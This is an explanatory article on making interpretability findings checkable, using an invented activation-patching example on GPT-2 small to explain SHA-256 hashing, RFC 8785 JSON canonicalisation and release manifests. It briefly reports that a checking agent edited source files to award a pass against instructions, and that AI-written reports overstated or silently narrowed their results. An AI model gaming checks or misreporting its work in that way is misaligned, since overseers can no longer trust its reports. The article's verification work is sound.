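# Making interpretability results verifiable: content hashes, sealed artifacts and public registries

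## What an interpretability result consists of, and what can be checked

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. A language model contains millions or billions of numbers that were set by training, not written by a person, so its developers can see that it answers correctly without knowing how. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) defines the mechanistic branch of the field as the search for algorithmic explanations of a network's internal workings. It lists steering models and detecting hallucinations among the current uses of such explanations.

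Most readers see an interpretability finding as a sentence in a paper. That sentence is based on files such as prompts, code and tables of measurements. Methods from cryptography and software distribution let readers check some facts about those files without trusting the person who posted them.

The need for such methods has grown because research now appears faster than people can rerun it. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in submissions to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. AI agents that plan, run and write up experiments add to the volume. The study's three human experts needed an average of 2.2 hours to check one piece of interpretability research by rerunning and testing it, a rate at which a thousand pieces would take one person more than a working year. Over 90% of the 30 pieces in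 the study failed at least one reproducibility check. Automated reproductions also need checking. *Mechanist* (2026) presents an AI system that reproduces interpretability papers, with 16 papers as targets, and three human experts and two language models had to score the 48 attempts made by this system and two others.

### One result, file by file

The experiment below and its numbers are invented, but the task and method are real. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the station, John handed a ticket to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. An attention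 head is a component that moves information from earlier words to later ones, and "head 9.9" means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of the 144 heads matters most for picking the name. She uses activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break the method into three runs:

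1. In the clean run the model reads the sentence above, and the program saves the output of every head.
2. In the corrupted run the model reads the same sentence with the second "John" swapped for "Mary", so that the right answer flips to "John".
3. In the patched run the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the program overwrites one head's output with the value it saved from the clean run.

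If the answer moves back towards "Mary", the patched head carries information on which the choice depends. To put a number on "moves back", researchers usually take the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model assigns to a possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities. The logit difference *LD* is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and the patching score of head *h* is

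$$s(h) = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}}(h) - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. A head that makes the right answer less likely has a negative score. In the invented result, the averages over 500 sentence pairs are 3.6 for the clean runs, −3.4 for the corrupted runs and −1.3 for the runs with head 9.9 patched, so head 9.9 scores 2.1 / 7.0 = 0.30.

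The formula is still used, including on tasks unrelated to grammar. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies it to models that predict the rank of elliptic curves, a quantity from number theory. The input positions with the largest patching scores in the first layer differed from those that received the most attention, which is a fair reason to intervene on a model instead of only observing it.

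At the end of her experiment the researcher has:

- the weights of GPT-2 small, in one exact version;
- `prompts.json`, the 500 sentence pairs;
- `patch.py`, the code that carries out the interventions;
- `raw.csv`, the logit differences from 73,000 runs of the model (for each pair, one clean run, one corrupted run and 144 patched ones);
- `results.json`, the summary, with one score per head;
- a sentence in her paper: "Head 9.9 matters most for choosing the indirect object."

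Shortened, `results.json` looks like this:

```
{
  "model": "gpt2-small",
  "prompt_pairs": 500,
  "scores": {
    "0.0": 0.00,
    ...
    "9.6": 0.24,
    ...
    "9.9": 0.30,
    ...
    "11.11": -0.01
  }
}
```

The number 0.30 means little without the other files, because it depends on choices that the paper's sentence leaves out. Some of these choices are in the code. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) specifies that its patch acts on each head's output before the head's output matrix, at a point that the TransformerLens library labels `hook_z`. The patch replaces the old value rather than adding to it, and it applies only at selected word positions. Zhang and Nanda, in their experiments on the indirect-object task, patched a head at all positions. Other choices are in the arithmetic. The invented researcher averages her logit differences first and then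 divides. A colleague who divides for each sentence pair and then averages will get different scores from the same `raw.csv`, possibly in a different order. Lan and colleagues write the score without the denominator, which would give head 9.9 a score of 2.1. The ranking stays the same in this case because all 144 heads share one denominator.

### Five questions a checker may ask

| Question | In the example | What answers it |
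|---|---|---|
| Are these the same bytes? | Is the `results.json` on my disk the file that she posted? | A hash |
| Who issued them, and when? | Did she post it, and did she do so before a rival's paper came out? | A signature, a timestamp, an entry in a public log |
| Does the code give these numbers? | Does `patch.py`, run on `prompts.json`, return 0.30 for head 9.9? | A rerun, from a manifest that lists every input |
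| Does the claim hold under a new test? | Does head 9.9 still come first on new sentences, or with new code? | A fresh experiment, best with a plan fixed in advance |
| Is the interpretation right? | Is "matters most" a fair reading of "has the highest patching score"? | Controls, rival experiments and argument |

A matching hash ties a file to an expected value but cannot identify the publisher who supplied that value, as Fisa (2026) points out in *Caleta*, a company preprint, not peer reviewed, about running language models on local machines. An attacker who can replace `results.json` on a web page can usually also replace the hash printed beside it. Fisa's software therefore labels its verification reports "integrity_only". To learn who issued the file, the checker needs a signature or another channel that the attacker does not control.

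*Reproduction* means getting the reported result again from the same data and code, as when someone reruns the researcher's code on her prompts. *Replication* means testing her claim with new code, data or models. Usage varies. Bai and colleagues, for instance, call an independent rerun a replication and classify tests on new models and inputs as "generalizability".

Rerunning a project's code can reproduce its result when following its written instructions does not, and the reverse can also happen. One AI-written project in the study by Bai and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.66 between the outputs of a circuit (a set of components that together produce some behaviour) and those of the full model. The checking agent followed the project's stated instructions and got 0.72. The original code had scored only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. Rerunning that code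 unchanged would presumably have returned 0.66 and left the omission undetected.

Zhang and Nanda show the opposite hazard, in which each set of numbers may reproduce perfectly but the finding changes with the method. They located heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small twice, once by swapping names as in the example and once by adding random noise to the model's representation of the repeated name. When they measured effects by the probability of the right answer, the swap identified one of the three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, and three of the four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. With the same measure, the noise identified none of the name movers and two of the four steering heads. It also made head 0.10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had evidence that this head helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise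 puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend the swap. Repeating the invented experiment with noise would therefore probably give a different ranking, and whoever repeated it would have to decide whether the claim or the new test was wrong.

Interpretation is harder still to check, because the files can all be correct and the sentence describing the result still misleading. Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. One class, the backup heads, copies the name to the output only when the experimenter has knocked out the regular name movers, such as head 9.9. A checker who deletes head 9.9 instead of patching it may see little change in the output and conclude that the head hardly matters. Both measurements would be correct, and the disagreement would be about what "matters" means. Even the full 26-head account failed the most demanding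 of the paper's own tests.

Controls leave less room for such disputes. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses two throughout: patching in values from a prompt with the same rule but different words, and patching the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. An effect counts as the circuit's only if the real patch outperforms both. Reading a report against its own results also helps. Bai and colleagues found an AI-written report on the indirect-object task that concluded the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its own code put the circuit's share of the model's performance at −4.2%. Lan and colleagues recount a case in which two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. Matching digests would not have resolved the contradiction; it took a third paper to show that both were partly right and that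 their methods did not allow a comparison.

### What a hash does

A cryptographic hash function computes a value of fixed length, the hash or digest, from the bytes of a file. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, specifies the usual choice, SHA-256. It accepts any file shorter than 2^64 bits and returns 256 bits, which people normally write as 64 hexadecimal digits. The institute also publishes known answers, so that anyone can test a program informally. According to NIST's *NSRL Test Data*, a file that contains only the three letters "abc" has the SHA-256 digest

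```
BA7816BF 8F01CFEA 414140DE 5DAE2223
B00361A3 96177A9C B410FF61 F20015AD
```

and a file that contains the letter "a" one million times has

```
CDC76E5C 9914FB92 81A1C7E2 84D73E67
F1809A48 A497200E 046D39CC C7112CD0
```

The second file is more than 300,000 times as long as the first, and its digest has the same length.

Flipping one bit of a file changes about half the bits of its digest, in no visible pattern. Cryptographers call this the avalanche effect. If someone edits the score of head 9.9 from 0.30 to 0.31, the new digest of `results.json` looks unrelated to the old one. A checker who compares the two can tell that the file changed, but not where or by how much. Knowing that a file changed is still useful. In early runs, the checking agent that Bai and colleagues built sometimes edited the source files so that it could award a pass, against explicit instructions. They restricted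 its file access and tracked changes through GitHub. Comparing digests from before and after a run would also expose such an edit.

To be safe against deliberate forgery, a hash function needs preimage resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given digest, and collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same digest. Which property matters depends on who might cheat. A stranger who wants to pass off a false `results.json` under a digest that the researcher has already published must find a file that matches that digest. The researcher herself could prepare two files with the same digest in advance, one with head 9.9 on top and one with head 9.6, publish the digest, and later produce whichever file suits her. Her task is easier because any matching pair will do. Finding one by brute force takes about 2^128 attempts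 for a 256-bit hash, compared with 2^256 to match a fixed digest. A scheme meant to hold researchers to their own results therefore needs collision resistance.

MD5 and SHA-1, two older functions, are no longer collision-resistant. An ordinary computer can find an MD5 collision in seconds. In 2020, cryptographers reported a SHA-1 collision between two messages whose beginnings they had chosen freely. The computation took two months on 900 graphics cards and cost about $75,000, though they estimated it would cost $45,000 on cheap rented hardware. Both functions still catch accidents such as a truncated download. NIST (2022) recommends that US federal agencies replace SHA-1 as soon as possible with the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, or the newer SHA-3. NIST (2023) decided to remove SHA-1 from the standard, but by February 2025 it had not begun the redraft. Git, the version-control system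 behind GitHub, still names each version of a project by a SHA-1 digest by default. The best published collision attacks on SHA-256 get through about half of its 64 rounds.

No hash function can hide contents that are easy to guess. If the researcher publishes the digest of the words "head 9.9" as a secret prediction, anyone can hash all 144 possibilities and see which one matches. She can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before she hashes it.

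A hash also depends only on a file's bytes, not on what they encode. If a text editor adds a line break after "abc", the file's digest will differ from the one above. Two copies of `results.json` with identical scores will have unrelated digests if one contains an extra space. Programs can prevent such differences by writing the file in an agreed canonical form.

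## Writing result files so that equal data gives equal hashes

Result files often pass through several programs before anyone checks them. Suppose a colleague of the invented researcher opens `results.json` in JavaScript and saves it without editing anything. The score of head 9.9 changes from 0.30 to 0.3, because the parser (the code that reads the text into memory) keeps a number's value but not how it was written. This changes the digest, and someone who sees only the mismatch cannot tell the harmless save from a forgery.

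### How equal data ends up as different bytes

JSON is a text format that stores data as pairs of a name, or key, and a value. Its rules leave several choices to the program that writes the file:

- Keys may come in any order, so `{"layer":9,"head":6}` and `{"head":6,"layer":9}` hold the same data.
- Spaces and line breaks between the parts are optional.
- Many numbers have several spellings, such as 1, 1.0 and 1e0, or 1e-7 and 1e-07. The wording of the JSON standard seemed to ban the extra zero in 1e-07, although its formal grammar allowed it. The IETF's *Errata Verified* notice for RFC 8259 (2026) settles the point in favour of the grammar.
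- A character can stand for itself or appear as an escape, a code that begins with a backslash. The letter "a" may also be `\u0061`.
- Windows programs often end a line with two bytes where Linux programs use one.

Gao and Clark (2026), in *Same Data, Different Bytes*, measured how such differences affect AI agents that exchange data. They used DataFacts, a system for describing datasets to agents, whose checksum ignores key order and white space but changes when a program rewrites 34 as 34.0. Six language models had to decide whether a copy of a dataset matched the owner's record and, if so, answer a question from it. With a tool that compared this checksum, they accepted and correctly used equivalent copies in 28.5% of trials. A digest that also ignored differences in how numbers and text are written raised the rate to 98.8%. For altered copies, where the old checksum works as intended,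 justified rejections rose only from 93.8% to 97.4%. The 98.8% is unsurprising because Gao and Clark chose re-encodings that their method was built to handle. The 28.5% is more informative, since it suggests that agents seldom recover from a false mismatch by themselves.

The usual remedy is to agree on one byte form for each piece of data, the canonical form. A program that always gives the same output for the same input does not yet achieve this. Brömme (2026), in *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class*, a working draft, states the requirement as

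$$dec^{-1}(\{x\}) = \{enc(x)\}$$

Here *enc* writes an object *x* as bytes and *dec* reads bytes as an object. The left side is the set of all byte strings that *dec* reads as *x*, and the condition is that this set contains only the string that *enc* writes. If an encoder always writes one half as "1/2" but the reader also accepts "2/4", the encoding is predictable but not canonical. The condition can fail because several byte strings stand for one object, which produces false alarms, or because one byte string stands for several objects, which hides real changes.

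### RFC 8785, rule by rule

*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, RFC 8785, June 2020) defines a canonical form for JSON. The RFC is informational, not an Internet standard. It takes most of its rules from ECMAScript, the standard behind JavaScript, because web browsers already follow them.

The input must be valid I-JSON, a subset of JSON that *The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015) defines for exchange between programs. No object may contain the same key twice, all text must be valid Unicode, and every number must fit a double, the 64-bit format most languages use for numbers with a decimal point. A double holds about 16 significant decimal digits.

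The output has no white space between its parts. Arrays, which are JSON's ordered lists, keep their order, since the order may carry meaning.

Each number is written with the fewest significant digits that still read back as the same double. In Rundgren and colleagues' example, `4.50` becomes `4.5`, `2e-3` becomes `0.002`, `1E30` becomes `1e+30`, and `333333333.33333329` becomes `333333333.3333333`. Positive numbers from 0.000001 up to just below 10^21 are written without an exponent, and larger or smaller ones with one. Python switches to exponents sooner, below 0.0001 and from 10^16 upwards, so a p-value of 0.00002 is written as `2e-05` in Python and as `0.00002` under the RFC. The Rust code in Docs.rs' *canon-json 0.2.1* needs an extra step to insert the plus sign in `1e+30`.

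In strings, a program must escape the double quote, the backslash and the 32 control characters, such as tab and line feed. It must write every other character unchanged. If a string contains half of a two-part character code (a "lone surrogate"), the program must stop with an error.

Keys go in ascending order of their UTF-16 code units, including in nested objects. Unicode gives every character a number, and UTF-16 stores that number in one 16-bit unit or, for numbers above 65,535, in two. The grinning-face emoji has the number 1F600 in hexadecimal, which is higher than FB33, the number of a Hebrew letter. But the emoji's first UTF-16 unit is D83D, which is lower than FB33, so the emoji comes first. Python sorts by the full character number and puts the emoji last. The two orders agree for `results.json` because its keys contain only digits and full stops. (Both put head "0.10" between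 "0.1" and "0.2", which is harmless.) A table of effects with one key for each token in a model's vocabulary could easily contain keys that the two orders sort differently.

Finally, the program encodes the text as UTF-8, in which plain English letters take one byte each and the euro sign takes three (E2 82 AC).

### One record in two forms

Take a small record with an effect of 1.0, a layer, a model name, a note containing a euro sign, and a p-value of 0.0000001. A common Python recipe, `json.dumps(record, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"))`, writes

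```
{"effect":1.0,"layer":9,"model":"gpt2","note":"\u20ac","p":1e-07}
```

The RFC form of the same record is

```
{"effect":1,"layer":9,"model":"gpt2","note":"€","p":1e-7}
```

Both texts are valid JSON, and a parser reads equal values from them. They differ in the spelling of the effect, the escaping of the euro sign and the zero in the exponent. Putting each difference alone into the RFC form gives these lengths in UTF-8:

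| Version | Bytes |
|---|---|
| RFC form | 59 |
| with `1.0` for `1` | 61 |
| with `\u20ac` for `€` | 62 |
| with `1e-07` for `1e-7` | 60 |
| Python form, with all three | 65 |

No two versions have the same length, so no two are the same byte string, and their SHA-256 digests all differ. Anyone can confirm this in a few lines of Python:

```
import hashlib

versions = [
    r'{"effect":1,"layer":9,"model":"gpt2","note":"€","p":1e-7}',
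    r'{"effect":1.0,"layer":9,"model":"gpt2","note":"€","p":1e-7}',
    r'{"effect":1,"layer":9,"model":"gpt2","note":"\u20ac","p":1e-7}',
    r'{"effect":1,"layer":9,"model":"gpt2","note":"€","p":1e-07}',
]
for text in versions:
    data = text.encode("utf-8")
    print(len(data), hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest())
```

The `r` before each string stops Python from turning `\u20ac` into a euro sign before the string is hashed. In the original recipe, setting `ensure_ascii=False` would remove the escape but leave both number differences. To remove all the differences, the researcher needs a library that implements the RFC, such as the Python package `rfc8785` that Gao and Clark used.

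People call the Python recipe canonical anyway. *Post-Quantum Authentication Protocol for Internet of Medical Things* (2026) uses the term for the way its system serialises patient records before signing them. The recipe works as long as both ends run Python with the same settings. The name misleads only someone who writes a checker in another language and then sees valid records fail.

### Data that the scheme rejects or changes

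JSON has no way to write infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of a calculation such as 0/0), and an RFC 8785 program must stop if it encounters either value. Patching experiments can produce both, because the patching score for a sentence pair has a zero denominator if the clean and corrupted runs give the same logit difference. Python's standard library writes `NaN` into the file by default, so the problem appears only when someone tries to canonicalise the file. The researcher can store `null` instead and add a field that gives the reason.

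Duplicate keys are more dangerous, because many parsers accept them silently. Suppose a file lists head 9.9 twice, first with 0.30 and then with 0.03. Python keeps the last value, and another parser may keep the first. A checker who parses the file in Python and then canonicalises it gets the same digest as for a file that contains only 0.03, while a colleague whose parser keeps the first value reads 0.30. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording the decisions of AI systems, therefore has the receiver look for duplicates in the raw text, before a parser can discard one. Bray counts two keys as duplicates if they are identical after unescaping, so `"p"` and `"\u0070"` clash.

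Large integers can lose precision when stored as doubles. A double can represent every whole number up to 2^53, or 9,007,199,254,740,992, but only some above that, so 9,007,199,254,740,993 is rounded down to 9,007,199,254,740,992. Two experiments that differed only in using those two numbers as random seeds would have the same canonical record, which is Brömme's second kind of failure. Nanosecond timestamps are also at risk, because they are usually counted from 1970 and are now near 1.8 × 10^18, where neighbouring doubles are 256 apart. Rundgren and colleagues require such numbers to be written as strings.

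Unicode allows "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a combining accent. The two look identical on screen, but RFC 8785 does not convert one to the other, so they hash differently. Gao and Clark convert both to a single form, NFC, before they apply the RFC. Some parsers also convert date strings when they read them. In an example from Rundgren and colleagues, the time `2019-01-28T07:45:10Z` is written back with `.000` added to its seconds, which changes the hash. A parser must keep such strings unchanged until the canonical bytes have been generated.

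RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* lists two verified corrections to the scheme. The first, from September 2020, fixes a section number in a reference to the ECMAScript standard. The second, from May 2024, concerns negative zero. Doubles have a positive and a negative zero, and the RFC writes both as `0`, which loses the sign. The correction advises parsers to report an error when they encounter `-0`. In practice, negative zeros come from rounding. For example, Python rounds a score of −0.004 to `-0.0` at two decimal places. Adding 0.0 to every rounded score before saving turns negative zeros into positive ones.

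### A format that only resembles the RFC

*MathLedger* (Abdullah, 2026) describes a prototype that records the outcomes of checks on an AI system's reasoning in an append-only ledger. Each run comes with a list of files and digests, which also includes the SHA-256 digest of a registry of rules. The software computes this digest over "RFC 8785-style canonical JSON", with sorted keys, no white space and "ASCII-safe encoding".

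ASCII has 128 characters, which cover English letters, digits and basic punctuation. It has no euro sign, so an ASCII-safe encoder almost certainly writes € as `\u20ac`, while the RFC requires the character itself. If a rule in the registry contains €, ≤ or an accented name, a checker using a library that follows the RFC will compute a different digest from Abdullah's, even though nobody has changed the file. MathLedger's verifier treats a mismatched registry hash as a failure.

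The two formats write plain English strings the same way, so the difference between them is easy to miss. They may still write numbers differently. Abdullah gives no rule for writing numbers, and the registry includes limits on variance, so a limit of 1.0 might be enough to make the two outputs differ. By using the word "style", he avoids claiming conformity, but the developer of an independent checker has to guess the rules he doesn't state.

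Programmers can check their code against published test cases. Abdullah documents expected digests for one demonstration run. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026), a design for identifying and finding resources on agent networks, recommends publishing the canonical bytes alongside the expected hashes. If the hashes don't match, comparing the bytes shows where the first difference is. The reference suite for RFC 8785 has roughly 286,000 test cases, according to Nora Foundation's *Canonicalization (RFC 8785 JCS)*. They target recurring implementation bugs in the handling of sorting, number formats, lone surrogates, and negative zero or NaN. The foundation wrongly states that exponents have no plus sign, although the RFC's example has `1e+30`. A programmer who followed that statement would get every number from 10^21 upwards wrong.

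### Choosing what to hash

The simplest method is to hash the file exactly as it is stored. Every operating system has a tool for this, it works for any format, and no parser can introduce an error. It also detects every change, including those that a canonical form removes. However, a program that reads and rewrites the file can change the hash even if the data stay the same. Git does this on some Windows installations by converting line endings when it checks out a project. This matters little for files that people download and leave unchanged.

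Canonicalising first makes more sense when the data will pass through programs that rewrite it, such as databases and web services. *AEX* (2026), a protocol for attesting the responses of language-model services, canonicalises first because the JSON received may differ from the original in white space, field order or number spelling. The checker then depends on a correct library. Canonicalising also removes distinctions that may matter. For example, a score of 0.30 suggests two measured decimals, but the RFC turns it into 0.3. Gao and Clark warn against ignoring decimal places that convey a measurement's precision.

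The researcher can get most of both advantages by saving `results.json` in canonical form from the start and hashing that file. Canonical text is still valid JSON, so readers need no special software to open it. Anyone can check the file with an ordinary hashing tool, and a colleague whose software has rewritten it can canonicalise the new copy to recover the original bytes. The drawback is that the whole file is on a single line, which makes it unpleasant to read and line-by-line comparison useless. She can provide an indented copy for people to read and compare.

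Storing numbers as strings protects them from all reformatting. Canonicalising under the RFC leaves `"0.30"` unchanged, and a 64-bit seed keeps all its digits. But the researcher must then format the numbers consistently, because `"0.3"` and `"0.30"` are different strings, and every program that uses the file must convert them before calculating. This is worth doing for seeds, large identifiers and nanosecond timestamps, but for 144 patching scores it is mostly an inconvenience. Gao and Clark offer an alternative for files with ordinary numbers. After canonicalising, their program reads the result back, compares each number with the original as an exact decimal, and rejects the file if any has changed.

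Rounding before hashing is tempting for a different reason. Two runs of the same code may give scores that differ in the seventh decimal, and rounding to two decimals looks like a way to make their digests agree. It often works, but every rounding rule has boundaries. A score of 0.2949999 rounds to 0.29 and one of 0.2950001 to 0.30, so the digests of the two files still differ. If each of *n* values differs between runs by about δ, the rounding step is *w*, and the values fall evenly and independently between the boundaries, the chance that at least one pair splits is about

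$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\delta}{w}\right)^n$$

When values differ by one millionth and are rounded to the nearest 0.01, the chance that at least one rounds differently is 1.4% for the 144 scores in `results.json` and 99.9% for the 73,000 values in `raw.csv`. A coarser step lowers this chance but hides larger changes. Even at 0.01, someone could raise a score from 0.296 to 0.304 without changing the digest, and if two heads had those scores, readers couldn't tell from the record which matters more. Identical values can also round differently, since Python rounds 0.125 to 0.12 and JavaScript's `toFixed` gives 0.13.

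Rounding numbers before publication is fine, provided the hash covers the rounded file as published. Deciding whether two runs agree closely enough requires comparing the numbers themselves, with a stated tolerance.

### Tensors and tables

Many interpretability results are too large for JSON. Researchers store the weights of a probe or a sparse autoencoder in binary files as tensors, which are arrays of numbers with one or more dimensions. Binary files hold each number's bits directly, so they avoid the problem of decimal spelling, but byte order can still vary. The 32-bit number 1.0 is `00 00 80 3F` on most current machines and `3F 80 00 00` in files that put the most significant byte first.

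More often the differences come from how the numbers are packaged. A file in the safetensors format, which is common for model weights, begins with a JSON header that lists the tensors and may include free-form metadata. If two programs write that header in different orders, the files differ even though every weight is equal. NumPy's `.npz` files are zip archives, and the zip format has a field for each member's modification time. Parquet files, which hold large tables, can include the name of the software that wrote them. Different compression settings or library versions can also turn the same data into different bytes.

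One way to handle compression is to hash the decompressed data. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), on keeping checkable records of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), does this for its compressed traces, which have the same digest after decompression as the original input. The project's log of training updates also included a metadata annotation that had no effect on training, so two runs with identical updates could get different hashes. The project fixed this by hashing only a core record containing the step number and the digests of the gradient and of the model before and after the update.

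A "created" field with the current time in `results.json` would give every rerun a new digest, even if all 144 scores were the same. Leaving the field out of the hash solves this, but then anyone can change the date undetected, so facts that matter as evidence need their own digest, in a separate file if necessary.

To hash the contents of a set of tensors, a program can sort them by name and write each one as a line of canonical JSON with its name, number type and shape, followed by its uncompressed values in a fixed byte order. It then hashes the whole sequence. The shape is needed because a 2-by-3 array and a 3-by-2 array can consist of the same bytes. The order of the values must also be fixed, because one program may store the researcher's 12-by-12 array of scores row by row and another column by column. A reader who assumes the wrong order will find the score of head 9.6 under head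 6.9, but the score of head 9.9 is on the diagonal and stays in place, so checking it would not reveal the error.

Tables need a similar decision about row order. `raw.csv` has one row per run, and shuffling the rows changes none of the averages, so the researcher can sort the rows by sentence pair and head before hashing. In a log of training steps, the order is part of the data and must be kept.

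Computing a content digest takes more work than hashing the file and is easier to get wrong. For a probe that others will only download, a digest of the released file is enough. A content digest becomes useful when people are likely to convert the file to another format. If the conversion also shortens 32-bit numbers to 16 bits, most of the values change, and neither digest should match.

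## Building the manifest: what to list and how to bind it together

The digest of `results.json` covers only the 144 scores. Someone could replace `prompts.json` with an easier set of sentences, and the digest of the scores would still match. A manifest makes such a change detectable by listing every file of the result with its digest. It also lists the facts a stranger needs to rerun the work. Because the manifest contains the other digests, its own digest covers the whole release. If a single byte of `raw.csv` changes, the file no longer matches its digest in the manifest, and editing the manifest to match changes the manifest's own digest.

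### The order of work

The researcher builds the manifest after everything else:

1. She freezes the files. She copies everything she means to release into one folder and stops every program that writes to it.
2. She hashes each file.
3. She records each file's path and its size in bytes next to its digest.
4. She adds the provenance fields, such as the model, the method and the software.
5. She writes the manifest in canonical JSON.
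6. She hashes the manifest and stores that digest outside the part that she hashed.

After any later edit, even to a comment in `patch.py`, she has to go back to step 2. AutoMechInterp, an open-source benchmark that checks the evidence for claims about model internals, uses the same order. Its *Tutorial* instructs authors to write the test rules, claims and measurements first, then generate the manifest from the final bytes. Its *Determinism And Integrity* lists file changes after the manifest is created as one of the usual reasons why reruns of a check disagree.

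The path should be relative to the release folder, because a path that begins with the researcher's home directory won't work on another computer. A checking program should also refuse paths that lead out of the folder, such as `../../notes.txt`. *vst-bench-ml* (Hemimy, 2026) presents a Python package that generates audio datasets with music plugins and records how it made each sound. Its checker looks for every listed file under the dataset's root folder. The byte count lets the program detect a truncated download before reading the file, though it adds no security to a SHA-256 digest.

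### Where to put the last digest

Suppose the researcher hashes the manifest and pastes the digest into it. The paste changes the bytes, so the digest no longer matches. Hashing again gives a new value to paste, with the same result. A manifest that contained its own digest *d* would have to satisfy

$$\text{SHA-256}(\text{before} \,\|\, d \,\|\, \text{after}) = d$$

where ‖ joins pieces of text. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, each candidate *d* has a 1 in 2^256 chance of working, so a search is hopeless. For about 37% of manifests no such *d* would exist at all.

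One solution is to leave the digest field out of the hashed text. vst-bench-ml serialises its manifest in a canonical form without that field, hashes the text, and then adds the field. To check the digest, a program removes the field, serialises the rest and hashes it again. The rule needs exact wording, because a programmer who empties the field instead of deleting it will get a different digest from the same manifest.

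The other way is to use a separate file. *Source and artefact manifest*, a page from a package of stored numerical results, describes `MANIFEST.sha256`, which covers every file in the package except itself. Readers can check the package with one standard command, `shasum -a 256 -c MANIFEST.sha256`. This is the better choice for the invented researcher because readers can run the check without her software. She can put the digest of `manifest.json` into `manifest.sha256`.

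Published formats can be unclear about whether a manifest lists its own hash. AutoMechInterp's *File Formats And Schemas* counts `manifest.json` among four required files and describes it as holding the hashes of the required files. A manifest cannot contain its own hash, so this one presumably covers the other three.

Neither arrangement shows who wrote the manifest, as Hemimy acknowledges for vst-bench-ml. That requires a signature, which a tool such as OpenSSF Model Signing can create.

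### The manifest of the running example

Here is the researcher's `manifest.json`, with placeholders in angle brackets and invented byte counts:

```
{
  "code": {
    "commit": "<40 hex digits>",
    "repository": "<public address>",
    "uncommitted_changes": false
  },
  "environment": {
    "gpu": "NVIDIA RTX 4090",
    "operating_system": "Ubuntu 24.04",
    "precision": "float32",
    "python": "3.12.13",
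    "tf32": false,
    "torch": "2.11.0+cu128"
  },
  "excluded": ["model weights", "tokenizer files"],
  "files": [
    {"bytes": 6230, "path": "patch.py",
     "sha256": "<64 hex digits>"},
    {"bytes": 104512, "path": "prompts.json",
     "sha256": "<64 hex digits>"},
    {"bytes": 1533214, "path": "raw.csv",
     "sha256": "<64 hex digits>"},
    {"bytes": 3906, "path": "requirements.lock",
     "sha256": "<64 hex digits>"},
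    {"bytes": 1684, "path": "results.json",
     "sha256": "<64 hex digits>"},
    {"bytes": 912, "path": "runs.jsonl",
     "sha256": "<64 hex digits>"}
  ],
  "method": {
    "component": "attention head output",
    "corruption": "second mention of giver replaced by recipient",
    "heads": "all 144; layers and heads counted from 0",
    "hook_point": "blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_z",
    "logits_at": "last non-padding token",
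    "metric": "(mean LD patched - mean LD corrupted) /
               (mean LD clean - mean LD corrupted)",
    "patch_direction": "clean value into corrupted run",
    "positions": "all",
    "prompt_pairs": 500,
    "rounding": "2 decimals"
  },
  "model": {
    "name": "openai-community/gpt2",
    "revision": "<40 hex digits>",
    "weights_sha256": "<64 hex digits>"
  },
  "sae": null,
  "schema": 1,
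  "seed": 17,
  "tokenizer": {
    "padding_side": "right",
    "prepend_bos": true,
    "sha256": "<64 hex digits>"
  }
}
```

The real file holds the same data in RFC 8785 form, on a single line. The researcher sorts the list of files by path because the RFC does not reorder arrays. The two new files are `requirements.lock`, which gives the exact version of every installed package, and `runs.jsonl`, which logs every run she started, including those that failed.

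The entry `"sae": null` means that the experiment used no sparse autoencoder, whereas a missing entry could mean that the researcher forgot it. The `schema` number identifies the version of the manifest format, so a checking program written for a later version can recognise an old file. In climate science, climate-ref's *climate_ref_core.regression.manifest* describes a manifest with a similar version number and a second number that the author raises by hand to tie the published files to the original outputs they came from.

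### What goes wrong without each field

| Field | What can happen if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Model revision, weights digest | The files behind a name such as "gpt2" change, and a rerun loads other weights |
| Tokenizer and settings | One library adds a start marker to every prompt and another does not, so the model reads different inputs |
| Layer, hook point, positions | A checker who counts from 1 patches a different head |
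| SAE or probe file | A checker retrains the SAE and looks up feature 1,204, which is now an unrelated feature |
| Prompt set | Other sentences of the same kind give other averages |
| Corruption or ablation method | A checker adds noise instead of swapping names and gets another ranking |
| Metric | A checker who averages in a different order gets other scores from the same `raw.csv` |
| Seed | Randomly generated prompts or control heads come out differently |
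| Precision | Rounding differences swap two heads with close scores |
| Hardware | A different GPU adds numbers in a different order, and nobody can explain the small mismatch |
| Library versions | A new default setting changes the result although the code is the same |
| Code commit | A reader runs a later version of `patch.py` |
| Uncommitted changes | The commit identifies code that never produced the result |

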